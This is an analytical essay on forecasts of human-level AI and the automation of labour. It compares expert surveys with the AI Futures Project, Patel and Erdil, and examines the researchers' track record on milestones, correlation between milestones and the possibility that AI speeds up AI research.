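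The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also moved to early dates, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a later date in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

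| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| The same answers, merged by Adamczewski | 2024 | Either of the above | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | If before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
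| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | If before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
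| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

The panel expected this kind of AI later than its 2050 date suggests, because that date assumes the AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the chance rises in a straight line between the panel's dates, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. The dates also refer to when most panel members would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after a laboratory builds it.

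In 2023, AI researchers gave a date for AI that can do all work. In 2026, a panel of experts gave a later date for non-physical work alone. But the panel answered four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and its members might give earlier dates now.

### Why the survey has two dates for human-level AI

Anyone correcting the researchers' forecasts for past errors has to choose between their date for HLMI and their date for full automation of labour, which are decades apart. Full automation was forecast to come 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023.

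This gap is just as clear in the raw answers that Adamczewski published, so curve fitting did not create it. Among respondents who gave dates in 2023, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

The order of the questions may explain much of the gap between the 2047 and 2116 dates. People who dated full automation had just been thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, but people who dated HLMI hadn't been prompted to do this. Many of them may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one. If so, 2116 is the more considered date for every kind of work, and 2047 is closer to a date for most of it.

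Two other results from 2023 fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation. Respondents also predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2050, three years after HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people should presumably do mathematics better too.

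Alexander's less flattering explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot. He compares them with people in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". When people have no firm opinion, a small change of wording can greatly change their answers.

Adamczewski merged the two questions partly to stop readers from picking the date they prefer. Of seven academic works that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the later one. But a merged date doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. One large cluster of respondents thought full automation almost certain by 2080 and by 2100, while another thought it nearly impossible by either year. Even for the merged event, the middle half of respondents put the chance of it happening by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

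### What the early 10% dates can show

Some older forecasts of human-level AI include dates that have already passed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2022. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025.

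| Survey | 10% date | 50% date | Years to the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | About 27 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

Neither kind of AI had arrived by its 10% date, but this is very weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic. If they were right, each still had a 90% chance of not arriving by then. Suppose an observer in 2016 thought the researchers' 10% and a sceptic's 1% were equally likely to be the right probability of HLMI by the end of 2025. After 2025 passed without HLMI, the observer should favour the sceptic by only 52 to 48, because 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52.

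The same result is much stronger evidence against anyone who was confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2025. The observer should favour the researchers by nine to one over a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance by then.

When a milestone hasn't been reached by the date experts gave it a 10% chance, their later dates should also move back a little. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Someone who accepted those figures and learned only that the milestone hadn't been reached by 2022 should have moved the 50% date to about 2044. But much other evidence emerged in the same years, most of it pointing towards earlier dates.

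Collecting more surveys' 10% dates for human-level AI would not help much, since they would all concern one event, and a dozen misses would not count as a dozen separate failures. The AI Futures Project's forecast is easier to test, because its members gave roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

The table also counts against Alexander's suspicion that researchers always predict a hard problem is the same number of years from being solved. The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shrank. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used a slightly weaker definition, also gave 2060. After ChatGPT's release, surveyed researchers brought the date forward by 13 years.

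### Does accuracy on milestones carry over?

In 2023 Levermore thought the milestone results should make sceptics trust the researchers' long-range forecasts slightly more. Levermore had looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term, and found none either way. But there is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, which makes it plausible that it also carries over from short-term forecasts to long-term ones.

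Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked. They point out that nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A person may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass a certain test score next year but badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those in predictions that had already failed.

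Levermore suggested trusting the researchers' forecasts of transformative AI more because their milestone forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which looked fairly good. After ten years, the same milestone forecasts have a worse score of 0.33, so they no longer support that increase in trust. If accuracy on milestones carries over to the 2047 date, people should trust that date less than they did in 2023, and if it doesn't, the milestones give no reason to trust it.

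We have better reason to expect the researchers' faults to carry over than their skill. The habits that made their milestone forecasts unreliable also appear in their answers about human-level AI. The median answers were all round numbers: 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI, and 40, 70 and 100 for full automation. Changing the question format doubled the predicted wait for HLMI from 17 years to 34.

The fairest response is to be less confident that human-level AI will arrive between any two dates the researchers gave, and so to widen the range. They were 90% sure of nine milestones, but fewer than half of these arrived, while some they thought very unlikely did. The record is much weaker evidence on whether to move the middle of the range, or in which direction.

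### Should the dates be earlier?

Recent experience suggests moving the dates earlier. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated the last 18 months of progress, and for most of the tasks added to the 2023 survey, AI succeeded years before researchers expected. Forecasters who expect to revise their dates earlier should do so now.

Todd's own forecasts show how such a correction can work. By the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that had made his early forecasts too slow, and he says his later ones were more accurate. He knew why he had been wrong, so he had some reason to think the correction would keep working.

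If the cause of past forecasting errors is unknown, the correction to apply to new forecasts depends heavily on which past forecasts are graded and when. Alexander's review of the 2016 survey implied no correction, but his review of the 2022 survey, in the same article, implied a large one towards earlier dates. By December 2026 most of the 2016 milestones were late or overdue, which implies a correction towards later dates.

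Adjusting forecasts for past errors also risks counting the same evidence twice. The 2022 respondents badly underestimated language models, but by the 2023 survey researchers had seen ChatGPT and had already moved the HLMI date 13 years earlier, to 2047. Moving it earlier again because the 2022 forecasts were too late would partly repeat their correction. Some further adjustment may still be justified, since the 2023 respondents also underestimated the pace of progress in software and mathematics.

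Forecasters who expected very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if events continue at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. That delay of up to a year and a half is much smaller than the differences between the forecasts in the table.

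The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo's date for human-level AI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for a fully automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. These are different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Good forecasters should update on news, but revisions this large and frequent mean the next piece of news could easily move the dates again.

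### Scaling the forecast by past errors

A simple way to correct the HLMI date is to multiply the predicted wait by the arrival ratio of some milestone that has already been settled:

corrected date = 2023 + (24 × arrival ratio)

| Arrival ratio | Milestones with roughly this ratio | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Putnam competition (0.27) | 2030 | 2051 |
| 1 | Poker (1.04), 5 km race (0.99) | 2047 | 2116 |
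| 1.5 | Translation (1.35), laundry (at least 1.91) | 2059 | 2163 |

The estimated date depends on the choice of comparison task. Comparing human-level AI to a mathematics competition gives a date near Patel's, while comparing it to housework gives one well into the second half of the century. The arithmetic can't show which comparison is right.

Milestones that researchers placed about as far away as HLMI are a biased sample so far, because a task forecast to be 30 years away can have arrived by now only if it was early. Researchers put the Putnam competition 35 years away in 2016 and a Millennium problem 27 years away in 2023. AI did both very early, which would favour a low ratio. An AI-written bestseller and the translation of a newly discovered language were also distant forecasts, and neither has happened. If they eventually arrive late, the distant forecasts will look much more balanced.

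The Millennium problem's ratio of 0.11 is already too low for HLMI. Applying it to the HLMI forecast would have given a date in the middle of 2026, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The result also depends on the question format. Most of the ratios come from fixed-probabilities medians, but the 24-year wait combines both formats. The fixed-probabilities group alone expected HLMI in 17 years. Using that figure gives 2028, 2040 and about 2048, and the last of these dates is more than ten years earlier than the one based on the combined figure.

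Even the decision to multiply is questionable. If a robot meets the laundry milestone in the summer of 2027, it will have taken twice as long as forecast and arrived five and a half years late. Doubling the wait for HLMI moves it to 2071, while adding five and a half years moves it only to 2052. But adding or subtracting years can give an impossible date. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years before the forecast date, and subtracting 25 years from the HLMI date puts it in 2022, before the survey took place.

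### Slow tasks, fast tasks and AI research

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one. If T₁ to Tₙ are the arrival dates of all the tasks that people do, then

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to be able to do every task, so an early success brings it forward only if that task would otherwise have been the last one achieved. By this reasoning, the Navier–Stokes proof has little bearing on when HLMI will arrive, while robots' difficulty folding shirts matters a good deal. Physical tasks and tasks that require learning from little data deserve the most weight, because machines have been slowest to master them.

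The date when the last task becomes feasible is also later than most people would guess from the separate dates. If ten kinds of work each had an independent 50% chance of being feasible for machines by 2047, the chance that all ten would be feasible by then would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. For even odds on all ten, each would need about a 93% chance. Real tasks depend on many of the same advances, so the true effect is smaller, but it is another reason to think that 2047 is too early for literally every task.

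Sarma and colleagues draw the related conclusion that a system beating people in 80% of domains could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain. Counting completed milestones can mislead in the same way, because three of the 32 milestones on the 2016 list are robot tasks, and these represent much more than 3/32 of human work.

The main objection is that AI's progress on one task may affect its progress on others. AI research consists largely of mathematics, coding and computer experiments, which resemble tasks AI has done early. If AI can take over that research, it may speed up progress on everything else, including robots. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind because fast progress in areas where a computer can check the answer persuaded him that AI would soon be able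 to do AI research too.

The best evidence for this comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, run less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

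They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on figures from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be modest and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

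Erdil accepts that AI is helping researchers but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. That would require AI to find much better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, through many rounds of improvement, before the gains ran out. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers about the same idea were closer to Erdil's view. The median respondent gave the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Their late dates therefore partly reflect a belief that machines will not greatly speed up their own development.

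Kokotajlo responds to the problem of slow tasks by arguing that today's weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates its own research. Five tasks on the 2016 list offer a way to check this, because they require learning from very little data and no machine has publicly done any of them. If Kokotajlo is right, they should become feasible soon after AI takes over AI research. If they remain out of reach once that research is largely automated, the slow tasks do hold back the rest.

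Erdil puts full automation in 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both skills are long overdue by researchers' 2016 forecasts. Overdue tasks can therefore show that researchers were too optimistic in 2016, but they don't show that the remaining wait is long.

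### How much evidence 32 milestones provide

The milestones do not fail or succeed independently, and this limits every argument from the record. When events are equally correlated with one another, n of them carry about as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two milestones, from 0 for independent events to 1 for events that always happen together. Nobody has measured it for the survey, but 0.3 is a plausible value given how many milestones arrived with ChatGPT. Then

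32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3) = 32 / 10.3 ≈ 3.1

The 32 milestones therefore provide about as much evidence as three independent ones on whether the researchers' predictions were generally too early or too late. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about eight. Adding more tasks would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

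Suppose the researchers had correctly given every milestone a 50% chance. If the milestones were independent, the number that arrived would usually be within three of the expected 16. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, it would usually be between 7 and 25. The actual count of 11 to 18 fits that wider range, but so would most other counts.

Correlation between milestones weakens some findings more than others. If the nine milestones that researchers were 90% sure of had been independent, the chance that four or fewer would arrive would have been less than one in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, that chance rises to about one in 18 in a beta-binomial model, a standard way of handling correlated events. This is still fairly good evidence of overconfidence, but it isn't overwhelming.

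A general acceleration in AI would bring every milestone forward but would not by itself put mathematics ahead of Angry Birds. It can therefore explain why researchers misjudged the overall pace, but not why they misjudged the *order* of the milestones, so their errors about order also still count as evidence. An advance that helped only one domain, as ChatGPT did with language, is a better explanation for those errors.

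The same figures show that the record could reveal little about HLMI even if errors in forecasting it were as closely correlated with milestone errors as milestone errors are with one another. With a correlation of 0.3, the average error on all 32 milestones would account for only 28% of the variation in the HLMI error. The real figure is probably lower, since HLMI is much broader and further away than most of the milestones.

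A high correlation does make the milestones together a good measure of the forces that affected all of AI between 2016 and 2026, but they still cover only one decade. Whether progress will be faster in the next decade depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research, which it hardly did for most of the last one.

### Grace's case for rough estimates

Grace defends using the survey's dates despite these weaknesses, arguing in AI Impacts' FAQ that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already relying on a guess about how soon AI will become powerful. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

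Grace also argues that the surveys are informative about the field even if researchers' probability estimates are unreliable. The surveys showed that many AI researchers worry about AI causing a catastrophe, whereas people have often assumed that none do.

The milestone record supports part of this defence, because it gives no reason to think an official's private guess would have been better. Nobody wrote down and scored such guesses. But "often better" is not a high standard when a forecast of 50% for every milestone did about as well as the researchers or better. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and recommends responding with urgent and more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

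Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat the dates as scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a war they think unlikely, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Their examples of such evidence are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Officials can watch for these signs without knowing which forecast is right.

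A rough estimate is enough for many decisions. The 2023 answers imply a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031. If the record persuades someone to halve or double that figure, their estimate becomes 10% or 40%, and a government would have good reason to prepare in either case. The choice of event matters more, because in the same survey the chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 20% until 2051.
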